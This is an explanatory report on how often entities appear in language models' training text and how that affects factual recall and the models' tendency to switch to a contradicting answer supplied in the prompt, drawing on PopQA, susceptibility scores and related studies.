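# Entity Frequency and Context-Sensitivity in Language Models

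## Memory, context and the meaning of an override

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can draw the answer to a factual question from its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, or from its prompt, the text that a user or another program gives it. Often the two agree, or only one contains relevant information. Since at least 2021, researchers have asked what happens when they disagree, and whether the outcome depends on how well known the subject of the question is.

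Two questions about film directors will serve as examples. The first is who directed *Supercock*, a 1975 action film about an American cowboy who gets involved in cockfighting in the Philippines. TCM's catalogue entry for the film credits Gus Trikonis. The second is who directed *The Dark Knight*, and a great many people could answer Christopher Nolan without looking it up.

Suppose someone asks a model each question twice, first on its own and then after a false sentence, either "The director of *Supercock* is David Nutter" or the same sentence with the other film's title. Nutter is a real director who made neither film. Both questions, and the false sentence about *Supercock*, come from *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026). A model that names Trikonis when it sees only the question may well name Nutter when it also sees the false sentence. Researchers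 study whether the false sentence works as well when the model would otherwise name Nolan, and what it would mean if it didn't.

### One network, two sources

Training stores facts in a language model's weights, even though the explicit task is only to predict the next piece of text. As Chang and Bergen (2023) explain in *Language Model Behavior*, software first splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network outputs a probability of coming next for every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next would get a higher probability in future.

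A model learns who directed *The Dark Knight* through many small weight updates, not by writing "director: Christopher Nolan" into a table. A web page with the words "The Dark Knight, directed by Christopher" produces an update that makes "Nolan" slightly more probable after those words and similar ones, and thousands of other pages have the same effect. A page about *Supercock* makes "Trikonis" more probable in the same way, but there are few such pages, and between one and the next, training updates the same weights an enormous number of times on other text.

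When someone asks the question, the network again produces probabilities for the next token, and multiplying them token by token gives the probability of a whole name. If "Gus" has a probability of 0.4 after the question and "Trikonis" has 0.9 after "Gus", the full name has a probability of 0.36. (The figures in this and later worked examples are invented.) The probabilities of all possible answers make up the *answer distribution*. Depending on the settings, the model prints either a random draw from this distribution or its most probable answer. The printed text doesn't show the probability, so "Gus Trikonis" at 0.36 looks as certain as "Christopher Nolan" at 0.99.

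The false sentence changes the model's internal representations without changing its weights. The prompt's tokens pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer an operation called self-attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's representation. By the end of the question, that representation can contain the name "David Nutter" along with whatever the weights contribute for *Supercock*. Ordinary training also rewards using names from the context. A film review that names the director in its first line will probably name him again, so a network that raises the probability of names already in the text will predict the rest of the review better. The standard design has no switch that sends a question either to the weights or to the prompt, so both influence the same answer distribution.

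Most models in public use have also gone through *instruction tuning*, further training that teaches a model to follow requests and use the material supplied. This can make a model repeat what a document states even when its weights alone would have produced a different answer.

### The terms

An *entity* is the person, place, work or organisation that a question is about, which here is the film. *Memory* is what a model can answer from its weights alone. Researchers call it parametric knowledge because the weights are the model's parameters. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same test of whether a model can retrieve a fact without an outside source. Because this definition depends on what the model can answer, a fact that has left some trace in the weights but never appears in an answer doesn't count.

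*Context* is the text supplied in the prompt, such as a retrieved document or a user's claim. The *closed-book answer* is the model's answer without context. A *memory-context conflict* occurs when the context states a different answer from the closed-book one. An *override* is a conflict in which the model gives the context's answer.

A conflict is between the context and the model's own closed-book answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If the model names some third director for *Supercock*, the sentence about Nutter still conflicts with its answer, but there is no conflict if it happens to guess Nutter. An override can therefore replace a true answer with a false one, a false answer with another false one, or, when the document is right, a false answer with a true one.

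The *context-following rate* is the share of conflicts that end in an override. Some papers instead report the memorization ratio, the share in which the model keeps its closed-book answer. The two needn't add up to 100%, because a model can also hedge, refuse or name somebody else, so Jeripity Venkata scores a third outcome, "neither". Excluding these cases can raise the context-following rate. For example, if 200 conflicts produce 150 overrides, 30 kept answers and 20 "neither" outcomes, the rate is 75% with the 20 included and 83% without them.

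A rate of this kind registers only changes of answer. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, wanted a measure that would also register changes in the probabilities behind the answer, and they define it in two steps. Fix a question q about one entity. The persuasion score of a context c is

persuasion(c) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) · log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

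where the sum runs over all answers a. It is zero if the context leaves the answer distribution where it was, and it grows as the distribution moves. The *susceptibility score* of the question is the average of this over contexts, each weighted by its probability:

susceptibility(q) = Σ꜀ p(c) · persuasion(c)

The susceptibility score is the mutual information between context and answer, which measures how much knowing the context the model saw reduces uncertainty about the answer. The baseline p(a | q) is an average over contexts, so it may differ from the closed-book distribution. When the score is calculated with natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

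In a toy example, each film has only two possible directors and two equally likely contexts, one naming each director. If the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to whichever name the context states for the obscure film, the susceptibility score is 0.49 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69 (the logarithm of 2). If, for the famous film, the model assigns Nolan 0.99 when the context names Nolan and 0.90 when it names Nutter, the score is 0.02 nats. The false context lowers Nolan's probability by nine percentage points but leaves him the most probable answer, so the shift raises the susceptibility score slightly but does not affect the context-following rate.

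The measures also differ in that the susceptibility score averages over all kinds of contexts, including those that agree with memory, whereas the context-following rate covers only conflicts. Du and colleagues illustrate the general idea with a sentence that contradicts nothing outright. If a model is given a sentence in which Harry hugs Voldemort and asked how friendly the two are, it can draw on a great deal of training text about their enmity, but if the sentence is about Susie hugging Alia, it has little besides the hug to draw on.

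### Why a few entities get most of the mentions

*Exposure*, or entity frequency, is how often an entity, or an entity together with a given fact, appears in the training text. It varies enormously and is usually described by Zipf's law, a rule of thumb that the r-th most frequent item appears about 1/r times as often as the most frequent one.

If a thousand films obey the law exactly and the most-discussed one has a million mentions, the second has 500,000, the tenth 100,000, the hundredth 10,000 and the last 1,000. The films have about 7.5 million mentions in total. The top ten account for 39% of them, and the bottom five hundred account for 9%.

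Zipf's law describes this shape but doesn't explain it. One common explanation is that attention attracts more attention. A film that millions have seen gets reviews, sequels, lists of the best sequels, arguments about those lists, and news stories whenever its director makes something else, while a forgotten film gets only a catalogue entry.

Real counts are lopsided in the same way. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted mentions of countries in the training text of OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers published that text. China appears 441 million times, France 211.5 million, Brazil 67.3 million and Luxembourg 6.8 million. China therefore appears about 65 times as often as Luxembourg, which is not an obscure country. Films and minor public figures appear much less often.

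### Exposure, popularity, accuracy and prior strength

Saying that a model "knows" *The Dark Knight* better than *Supercock* conflates four quantities that researchers measure differently and that can diverge.

Measuring a model's exposure to an entity requires searching its training text. A plain search for names soon runs into problems because some entities have several names and some names are ordinary words, like the film title *Black*. Chan and colleagues, for example, had to add up the counts for "U.S.A.", "United States" and "the U.S." *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) instead used software that links each mention in a document to an entry in a reference database, which took about three weeks for 2.1 terabytes of text on a machine with 128 processor cores. The paper counted how often each entity occurs and how often pairs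 of entities occur together. The pair count is more relevant to answering a question about how two entities are related, since a thousand box-office tables could mention *The Dark Knight* without mentioning its director, Nolan.

Researchers use *popularity*, usually measured by Wikipedia page views, as a stand-in for exposure when they can't search the training text, either because the developer keeps it private or because the search costs too much. The standard source is PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions that Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) generated from Wikidata, an open database of facts, for *When Not to Trust Language Models*. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for PopQA* lists monthly page views for the subject of each question (such as a film) and, in a separate field, for the answer (such as its director). In the 450 PopQA questions that Jeripity Venkata selected, the subject's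 page views range from 27 to 492,490 a month.

Page views measure how often people look up an entity, which can differ from how often it appears in a model's training text. They are also counted for a particular month, and a new sequel can send people to an old film's page years after the training text was collected. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on time and may not match how often people discuss an entity on the web. A link between page views and overrides is therefore only indirect evidence about the role of exposure in training.

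Closed-book accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly without context. It measures memory imperfectly because some questions contain clues to their answers. For example, EntityQuestions, an older question set that Mallen and colleagues also used, has a question about the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce, which is Marseille. A model could get this right without having seen any mention of the canton, just as it could guess a person's nationality from their surname. The names of film directors are much harder to guess, which is one reason questions about directors make good tests.

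*Prior strength* is how concentrated a model's closed-book probabilities are on one answer. Entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, is one way to quantify it. If a model gives four directors' names a probability of 0.25 each, the entropy is 1.39 nats. If it gives one name 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 nats, and the prior is much stronger. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference, because a correct name at 0.30 with its nearest rival at 0.28 scores the same as a correct name at 0.97. A strong prior can also be wrong, since the model may give 0.97 to the wrong director.

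The papers don't always distinguish exposure from prior strength. Jeripity Venkata uses "parametric strength" for exposure and measures it by page views, so "strength" there refers to something outside the model. In this report, prior strength is a property of the model's probabilities. More exposure may well produce a stronger prior, but that needs to be tested because it doesn't follow from the definitions.

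### The claim and the question it raises

The central claim is that language models recall facts about rarely mentioned entities less well than facts about common ones, and that they more readily abandon their answers about rare entities when text in the prompt contradicts them. Neither part entails the other. A model might recall the names of very few obscure directors but keep those names when the prompt contradicts them. It might also follow the prompt every time, for *The Dark Knight* as much as for *Supercock*, in which case rarity would not affect overrides, however much it affected recall. Claims about overrides in particular need to specify the model, the measure and the kind of prompt, because a document followed by a question is a different test from a conversation in which the model has already given an answer.

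If a model switches its answer on *Supercock* from Trikonis to Nutter, the printed answers don't show whether it gave up a belief. It could have put a probability of 0.95 on Trikonis before the switch, or only 0.36, with the rest scattered over dozens of names. In the second case, it may hardly have had a belief to give up. It could also have kept its belief and merely reported what the document states. The override may therefore not be a *belief conflict*, a case in which a model appears to hold two incompatible beliefs or to abandon one when contradicted.

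How one interprets an override depends partly on what one thinks causes it, and there are three main views. The first is that an answer is harder for a contrary text to displace the more often the training text paired the entity with the fact. The second is that an answer is displaced when the model also learned rival answers in training, however often the entity itself appeared. The third is that most cases depend on how the document is written and what the prompt asks the model to do with it, and that differences in memory matter only when these factors don't settle the outcome.

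## How exposure in training affects what a model can recall

The evidence on recall is stronger than the evidence on overrides, largely because some developers publish their training text, which lets researchers count what it contains. Researchers must first choose what to count, and every choice introduces its own errors.

### Counting exposure

Software that links mentions to database entries handles alternative names and titles such as *Black* better than a plain search does, but it sometimes picks the wrong entity or overlooks a mention. A count of zero can therefore mean either that the entity never appears or that the software missed every mention. Researchers often discard the zeros for this reason, which leaves the rarest entities out of their results.

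Pair counts come closer to measuring exposure to a fact, but they are also inaccurate. For the question of where Dante was born, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* counts the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, but some of these may not say that he was born there. When the researchers read one document counted this way for each of 300 trivia questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% contained nothing useful. A count of 1,000 documents may include only about 330 from which a model could learn the answer.

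Accuracy rises with the pair count, but also with the number of documents that mention the subject alone or the answer alone. Among questions whose subject and answer appear together in fewer than five documents, however, neither of these other counts correlates with accuracy. They seem to correlate with it elsewhere mainly because common entities appear alongside a wider range of entities, including the right answers.

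This is a problem for page views, because a film's page views are the same whether the question is about its director or its composer, even if people write about the director much more often. Where the training text is private, Kandpal and colleagues instead estimated pair counts from a similar public collection. Across five public collections, the rank correlations between pair counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that the questions were in the same order in both collections. A fact that is rare in one large collection of web text is therefore usually rare in another, though these correlations don't measure how closely page views match the counts in either.

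### From correlation to cause

Kandpal and colleagues gave trivia questions to two families of models with public training text, GPT-Neo (125 million to 20 billion parameters) and BLOOM (560 million to 176 billion). Each prompt contained four questions with their answers, followed by the test question. The largest BLOOM model answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten training documents contained both the question and answer entities, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. On questions with more than 100,000 such documents, it was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model.

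To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, the researchers looked at Natural Questions, a dataset in which several people answered each question using a Wikipedia page. Unlike the models, these people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so the rare questions are unlikely to be confusingly worded or have disputed answers. But the people had the text in front of them, so the comparison doesn't show how hard the facts are to remember.

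The retraining test is better evidence of a cause. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web pages. They then grouped trivia questions by how many documents contained both the subject and the answer (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) and chose 100 questions from each group. They deleted every such document for the chosen questions and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many of these documents, but about as badly as the first on questions that had had few.

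Because both models answered the same questions, the difficulty of the questions can't explain the drop. However, the deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also had about 30% less training and was slightly worse in general. A comparison with a model trained on C4 minus a random 30% would have separated the effect of less training from the effect of losing the relevant documents. Still, a slight general decline is unlikely to account for a large drop concentrated in the questions with the most relevant documents. Because the test removed all the relevant documents at once, it shows that models recall these facts because of the documents that mention them, but not how much each additional document helps.

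### Do larger models reach the rare facts?

*When Not to Trust Language Models* tested ten models on PopQA, whose questions cover 16 types of relationship, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. Without retrieved text, davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, did best, answering about 35% of the questions correctly, while GPT-Neo with 20 billion parameters got 25%.

The correlation between the logarithm of a question's page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for davinci-003 but about 0.1 for GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters. At this scale, larger models depended more on popularity because the smallest ones also failed on many popular entities. The effect of popularity also varied with the relationship asked about. Accuracy on directors rose clearly with popularity, whereas accuracy on countries was high throughout, probably because the country can often be guessed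 from the name. For some other questions, models tended to fall back on the most common answer, such as "red" for a colour.

Nearly all the improvement from increasing model size was on questions about entities with more than 10,000 page views a month. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, the 20-billion version 16%, and davinci-003 19%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models lower the popularity an entity needs for reliable recall, but that no practical increase in size would lower it far into the long tail of unpopular entities.

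Kandpal and colleagues, by contrast, described scale as highly beneficial for rare facts. The two papers define rare facts differently and disagree less than they seem to. On Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, each tenfold increase in BLOOM's parameters added about the same number of percentage points to its accuracy. Scale therefore helped, but if that trend continued, matching human accuracy would take a model with more than 10¹⁸ parameters, millions of times larger than BLOOM. The required size varied with the model family and the questions, and the paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example. Both figures mainly show that Kandpal and colleagues didn't expect size alone to solve the problem. Both are also based on the assumption that training methods and data would stay as they were in 2022.

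### Adding a retrieved document

The obvious remedy is *retrieval*, in which a search program finds a relevant text and puts it in the prompt. Mallen and colleagues gave the models one Wikipedia paragraph per question. With paragraphs chosen by Contriever, a search program based on a neural network, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters outperformed davinci-003 working from memory. The results for davinci-003 itself show how much the paragraph could help or harm:

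| davinci-003 on PopQA | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with and without the paragraph | 24% | 83% |
| Wrong alone, correct with the paragraph | 17% | 88% |
| Correct alone, wrong with the paragraph | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong with and without the paragraph | 49% | 11% |

Adding the retrieved paragraph corrected the model's answer on 17% of the questions and turned a right answer wrong on 10%, a net gain of seven percentage points. The gains came mostly from questions about unpopular entities. For popular entities, the model was at least as accurate from memory as with retrieval.

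The model answered the spoiled questions correctly until it was given a paragraph. They resemble overrides, but the table doesn't show which ones involved a genuine conflict between memory and context. The paragraphs seldom contained the right answer, but they didn't necessarily state a wrong one either. For example, a question about who directed *The Dark Knight* might bring up a paragraph about the film's music, which could mislead the model into naming the composer without contradicting what it remembered about the director.

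Mallen and colleagues turned this pattern into a rule called Adaptive Retrieval. For each type of relationship, they used a set of practice questions to find the page-view threshold that gave the highest accuracy. The system retrieves a text only when an entity falls below the threshold. In the best version, davinci-003 used Contriever for the less popular entities and wrote its own background paragraph before answering questions about the others. This version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points higher than any method that treated every question alike. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less because their memory was rarely the better source, so the system almost always retrieved a text.

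Above the threshold, the model's memory is more accurate than a retrieved paragraph. The threshold depends on both the model and the quality of the search, and a better search program would raise it. It doesn't show which source the model will follow when the two disagree. Even if a model followed the text for every film, popular or not, the rule would still be useful, because it withholds the text where following it would lower accuracy.

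### Why one mention is rarely enough

Real training text makes it hard to measure how many repetitions a model needs to learn a fact, because nobody knows exactly how much information a web page contains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing people with randomly chosen birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects of study and employers. A program wrote short biographies of them from varied sentence templates. Because the details were random, the researchers could calculate how many bits of information (one bit distinguishes between two equally likely options) a model had to store to reproduce them.

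Models trained on each fact 1,000 times reached a peak storage of at least 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one occurrence of a fact during training, however it is worded, so a single pass through a large collection of text can include many exposures to the same fact.

The capacities translate into numbers of people as follows. Each invented person's details could take about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ equally likely combinations, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 47.6, so each person requires 47.6 bits (leaving out the name). A model with 100 million parameters can then hold

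100,000,000 × 2 ÷ 47.6 ≈ 4.2 million people

after 1,000 exposures each, but only about 2.1 million after 100. The network is the same size in both cases, and the only difference is how often it met the facts.

Competition from other facts can matter far more than this factor of two. In another experiment, seven-eighths of the training text described a separate population of 100 million people, most of whom never appeared more than once. This cut the model's capacity for the useful facts by a factor of about 20, even though it still saw each of them 100 times. If the same factor applied to the model above, it would hold about 105,000 people instead of 2.1 million. When the extra text instead repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people, there was no loss. Rare facts therefore seem harder to store when the training text contains many other rare facts, even though the model learns almost none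 of those others.

The loss in stored knowledge shrank to a factor of two when every useful biography began with a special marker, much as a reliable website's address might precede its pages. Limited space therefore doesn't fully explain the loss, and a fact's frequency alone doesn't determine how well a model learns it. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain.

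A model also learns less from a thousand copies of one sentence than from a thousand different sentences. Earlier work by the same authors found that models trained on a single fixed biography per person could reproduce its wording but could rarely answer questions about it, so they didn't remember the facts by the definition of memory used here. If most of the pages about *Supercock* copy one catalogue entry, a plain count of pages will overstate the model's useful exposure.

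These experiments used small models, with at most half a billion parameters, and gave every useful fact the same number of exposures, so they don't establish a minimum for real models. Later estimates of capacity are similar. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Morris and colleagues estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, and Lu and colleagues calculated that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

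### The same fact under another name

Entity counts add together mentions of a film or person under all of its names, as if a mention under one name helped equally with questions that use another. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* using Wikipedia's redirects, which take readers from an alternative name or common misspelling to the right article. Their dataset, RedirectQA, has 14,672 facts. Each fact has one question that uses the title of the entity's Wikipedia article and at least one that uses another name, all with the same correct answer.

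Pythia-12B, a model whose training text is public, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ. When the question called him Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, the model answered that he was an actor. Sometimes the less official name worked better. The model answered that José García Castro played baseball, but it correctly answered soccer when the question called him Pepillo II.

In a pilot with this model and an expanded version of PopQA, changing the name used for an entity turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. In more than four-fifths of these pairs, the model answered correctly when given the article title. Nishida and colleagues then ran RedirectQA on 13 models, including GPT-4o-mini, and found such changes in all of them. Variant spellings disrupted answers the least, while alternative names and abbreviations disrupted them the most. Initials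 like "NYT" were especially difficult. Larger models were often more consistent.

Mentions of an entity under one name help a model answer questions that use another name, but only in part. In Pythia-12B, accuracy correlated with both the entity's total mentions (0.218) and its mentions under the name used in the question (0.183). Because the two counts tend to rise together, the researchers also calculated each correlation with the other count held constant. The total still correlated with accuracy at 0.142, which would not be expected if the model learned each name separately, and the name's own count correlated at 0.074. The name's own count added nothing for article titles, but for alternative names it mattered more than the total in the largest OLMo 2 model (0.114 against 0.065).

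These correlations are also small. A value of 0.218 accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy between questions. Kandpal and colleagues' steep curves are consistent with this, because each point averages at least 500 questions, which hides the differences between individual facts. Nishida and colleagues also counted mentions of the subject alone, which is a weaker measure of exposure to the fact than a pair count. Still, exposure predicts recall much better for a large group of films than for any one of them. If a model doesn't name the director of *Supercock*, the film's obscurity is a likely reason, but the model may recall the name when the question is worded differently.

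Training after pretraining can also affect recall. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) compared 31 models from ten families and found that instruction-tuned versions consistently recalled fewer facts than versions without the tuning. Two models with identical exposure to a film during pretraining may therefore give different closed-book answers if only one was instruction-tuned.

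### Recent models and obscure facts

The largest models in these early studies are now several generations old, and their successors recall much more. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tests obscure knowledge with 1,000 questions selected from an earlier set by OpenAI. A typical question asks how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride, a college team, in the 2017–18 season. Without search tools, GPT-4o answered 34.4% correctly, GPT-5 50.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.3%. With tools, performance was nearly perfect.

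Such scores partly depend on how often a model guesses. Claude Opus 4 answered only 19.2% of the questions correctly, but it attempted only 35.5% of them and got 54.1% of those right. Its memory may well be better than its score suggests, because it got no credit for questions it declined to answer but might have gotten right.

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) ask models 6,000 difficult questions on 42 subjects, including law, medicine and software, and instruct them to answer only if confident. They report accuracy and an index, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the test appeared in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, suggested that Grok 4 may have ranked so high because of its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters.

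Accuracy has since risen considerably. GPT-5.5 led a 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard with 57%, and Claude Fable 5.1 leads a later one with 68%. Guessing doesn't explain the improvement, since Claude Fable 5.1's index of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrong, compared with about 49% for GPT-5 when the test was launched.

Size also continues to help with obscure facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on 1,094 questions about little-known matters on which sources give more than one account. Open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave all the documented accounts in 5.48% of cases on average. The best model with more than a trillion parameters did so in 52.38%. The gain is much larger than the one Mallen and colleagues saw between GPT-Neo and GPT-3, though the questions differ and the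 larger models probably also had better training.

These results don't directly show whether the gap between rare and common facts has narrowed, because none of the tests sorts questions by exposure or popularity. Their designers also chose questions that were difficult for leading models. Haas and colleagues, for instance, discarded questions that three earlier leading models all answered correctly. Older sets such as TriviaQA had become so easy that they no longer distinguished new models from one another, so the standard tests now cover more obscure facts.

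The gap in recall between common and rare facts can also narrow in one part of the frequency range and widen in another. Suppose an old model recalls 60% of facts with a million mentions, 20% of those with 10,000 and 5% of those with 100, and a new model recalls 95%, 75% and 10%. The gap between the most common facts and the middle group has halved, from 40 points to 20, while the gap between the middle group and the rarest has grown from 15 points to 65. The recent scores most plausibly reflect a similar pattern. Recall has improved a great deal for facts that models could not recall in 2022, and the steep drop has probably moved to rarer facts.

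An entity's page views alone don't indicate how well a model recalls it, because recall also varies between models. A film that was obscure to GPT-3 may be familiar to a model released in 2026, so an experiment that compares overrides for "rare" and "common" films needs to check the tested model's closed-book answers.

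## The view that exposure decides

If exposure decides whether a model follows a text or its memory, a document that names the wrong director should change a model's answer less easily for *The Dark Knight* than for *Supercock*, because thousands of web pages name Nolan as the director of the first and only a few name Trikonis as the director of the second. This argument assumes that exposure strengthens a model's prior and that a stronger prior takes more evidence to change. Either assumption could be wrong, since a model might be as certain of a fact after a few pages as after thousands, or it might be far more certain about Nolan and still give whatever name the document contains.

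### Why a strong prior should resist

Probability theory supports the second step. Suppose a model has only two candidates for a film's director, the one it remembers and the one in the text. Its *log-odds* for the remembered director are the natural logarithm of his probability divided by his rival's. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, becomes simple addition in this form, as *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) sets out:

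log-odds after the text = log-odds before the text + log [ P(text | remembered director) / P(text | rival) ]

The last term is the weight of the evidence. If the sentence about Nutter is 20 times as likely to appear when Nutter directed the film as when the remembered director did, it weighs about 3 nats against memory. The following toy sum applies this sentence to a weak memory and a strong one:

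| Toy sum | Weak memory | Strong memory |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds before the text | 1 nat | 6 nats |
| Probability of the remembered director before | 0.73 | 0.998 |
| Weight of the text | −3 nats | −3 nats |
| Log-odds after the text | −2 nats | 3 nats |
| Probability of the remembered director after | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The text shifts both memories by the same 3 nats, but only the weak one gives way.

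A second, equally artificial calculation shows how exposure could build such priors. Suppose the model starts as if it had seen one page for each director, and its probabilities follow the proportions of all pages seen, including those two. Two more pages naming Trikonis bring the odds to 3 to 1, or 1.1 nats. Reaching 6 nats takes about 400 pages. After that, each doubling adds only about 0.7 nats, so resistance should grow with the logarithm of exposure rather than the raw count. This assumes that none of the added pages name Nutter. If a tenth of them did, the odds would level off near 9 to 1, or 2.2 nats, however many pages there were. The view that competing memories decide starts from this possibility.

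Two papers use sums of this kind to model real systems. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes how a language model picks up a concept from examples in its prompt by adding the weight of the examples to the model's initial log-odds. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) fits a similar model to a task about the structure of graphs. In both, the evidence grows more slowly than the amount of text. If it grew with the square root of the number of sentences, cancelling a memory worth 6 nats would take four sentences each worth 3 nats on its own, whereas plain addition needs two. Both papers make the toy sum more plausible, but they don't confirm it because neither tests remembered facts about entities.

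The weak point of the analogy is that a language model predicts words and doesn't necessarily judge facts. Because documents tend to repeat names, "Nutter" could be the right prediction for the next name even if the model assigns near-certainty to Nolan having made the film. Bayes' rule applies to this prediction too, but the hypotheses are about how this document continues, and thousands of other pages about Nolan may matter little. Only experiments can settle how much a strong prior keeps the context from changing an answer.

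### What the susceptibility score measures

Du and colleagues designed their two scores to test whether models rely more on memory for familiar entities. The formula for the persuasion score is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The susceptibility score, the average of these divergences over contexts, is also a difference between two entropies:

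susceptibility = entropy of the average answer distribution − average entropy of the distributions after each context

A yes-no question keeps the arithmetic short. Suppose the question is whether Gus Trikonis directed *Supercock*, and there are two equally likely contexts, one confirming it and one denying it. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. The average is 0.5, so the persuasion score of the first context is

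0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

The second context has the same score by symmetry, so the susceptibility score is 0.37 nats. That is roughly 16 times the score for *The Dark Knight*, which was 0.02 nats with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90.

The result would change if the baseline were the closed-book distribution instead of the average over contexts. If the model's closed-book probability of "yes" for *Supercock* were 0.7, the mean of the two divergences from that baseline would be 0.46 nats. The extra 0.09 nats come from the distance between the context average of 0.5 and the closed-book probability of 0.7, and the result would no longer equal the mutual information.

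A model can have a low susceptibility score without having a strong prior. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 after both contexts, its susceptibility is zero, even though its prior is about as weak as possible. A model too small to connect the context with the question might behave like this.

### Real and invented entities

For their main experiment, Du and colleagues took 122 relations, such as a country's capital or a person's university, from YAGO, a public database of facts. For each relation, they sampled 50 real entities, such as Adele, and had GPT-4 invent 50 more of the same kind, such as Udo König. They left out invented names that appeared in the training text. Each relation had two *open* queries, which ask for a name or other fact, and two *closed* queries, which ask for a yes or no. They put 600 one-sentence contexts before these queries. A third were plain statements, a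 third were emphatic ("definitely"), and a third were denials ("is not"). They tested six sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 open queries (60%) and 61 of the 122 closed queries (50%). The effect was especially strong for questions about official languages. The gap generally grew with model size, and the smallest model had no significant gap on any query. This fits the exposure view, since a larger model stores more information about real entities and context should therefore change its answers about them less.

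There may still have been a difference on the other queries, even though it wasn't significant. Du and colleagues suggest that the model may have had weak priors about the real entities in those queries. They found some support for this among the open queries, where the gap tended to be wider when the real entities appeared more often in the training text. The closed queries showed no significant trend.

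Even where the gap is clear, it separates entities that appear in the training data from entities that do not. The claim about overrides compares entities that appear rarely with entities that appear often. *Supercock*, for example, is obscure, but it is a real film with at least a catalogue entry.

### Why rarity permits susceptibility but doesn't guarantee it

To compare degrees of exposure, Du and colleagues searched about a third of the Pile, the collection of text on which Pythia was trained, and counted how often each entity appeared within 50 words of its answer. On Pythia-6.9b, pairs that appeared together more often tended to have lower susceptibility scores, with a rank correlation of −0.23. The relationship is weak and accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in the susceptibility rankings.

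When the researchers plotted the scores against frequency, the points filled an area whose upper edge slopes downwards. The most susceptible rare pairs score well above the most susceptible common ones, but other rare pairs score low. High exposure thus seems to rule out very high susceptibility, but low exposure doesn't guarantee it. A rare entity might score low because the model learned the fact firmly from a few pages, because the name reveals the answer, or because the model makes little use of the context.

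Part of the slope could also come from sample sizes. If the frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, a random sample contains many more rare pairs than common ones, and the highest score tends to be higher in a larger group even if scores in both groups have the same distribution. The rank correlation doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence than the edge, although the correlation is small. Du and colleagues saw a similar edge at all six model sizes when they replaced the counts with the number of connections that YAGO lists for an entity under the relation in question. That number avoids a noisy search of the training text, but it measures exposure less directly.

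Later summaries can make the finding sound firmer than it is. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), for example, credits Du and colleagues with tracing models' behaviour in conflicts to entity familiarity, but a correlation of −0.23 supports familiarity only as one influence among several.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models*, repeated the comparison of real and invented entities with GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models, some of them instruction-tuned. Using the original sampling method, they again found lower susceptibility scores for real entities, but only slightly. They also tried a method, up to 70 times faster, that estimates how sensitive the answer distribution is to small changes in the numbers that represent the question inside the network. By this measure, real and invented entities were about equally susceptible.

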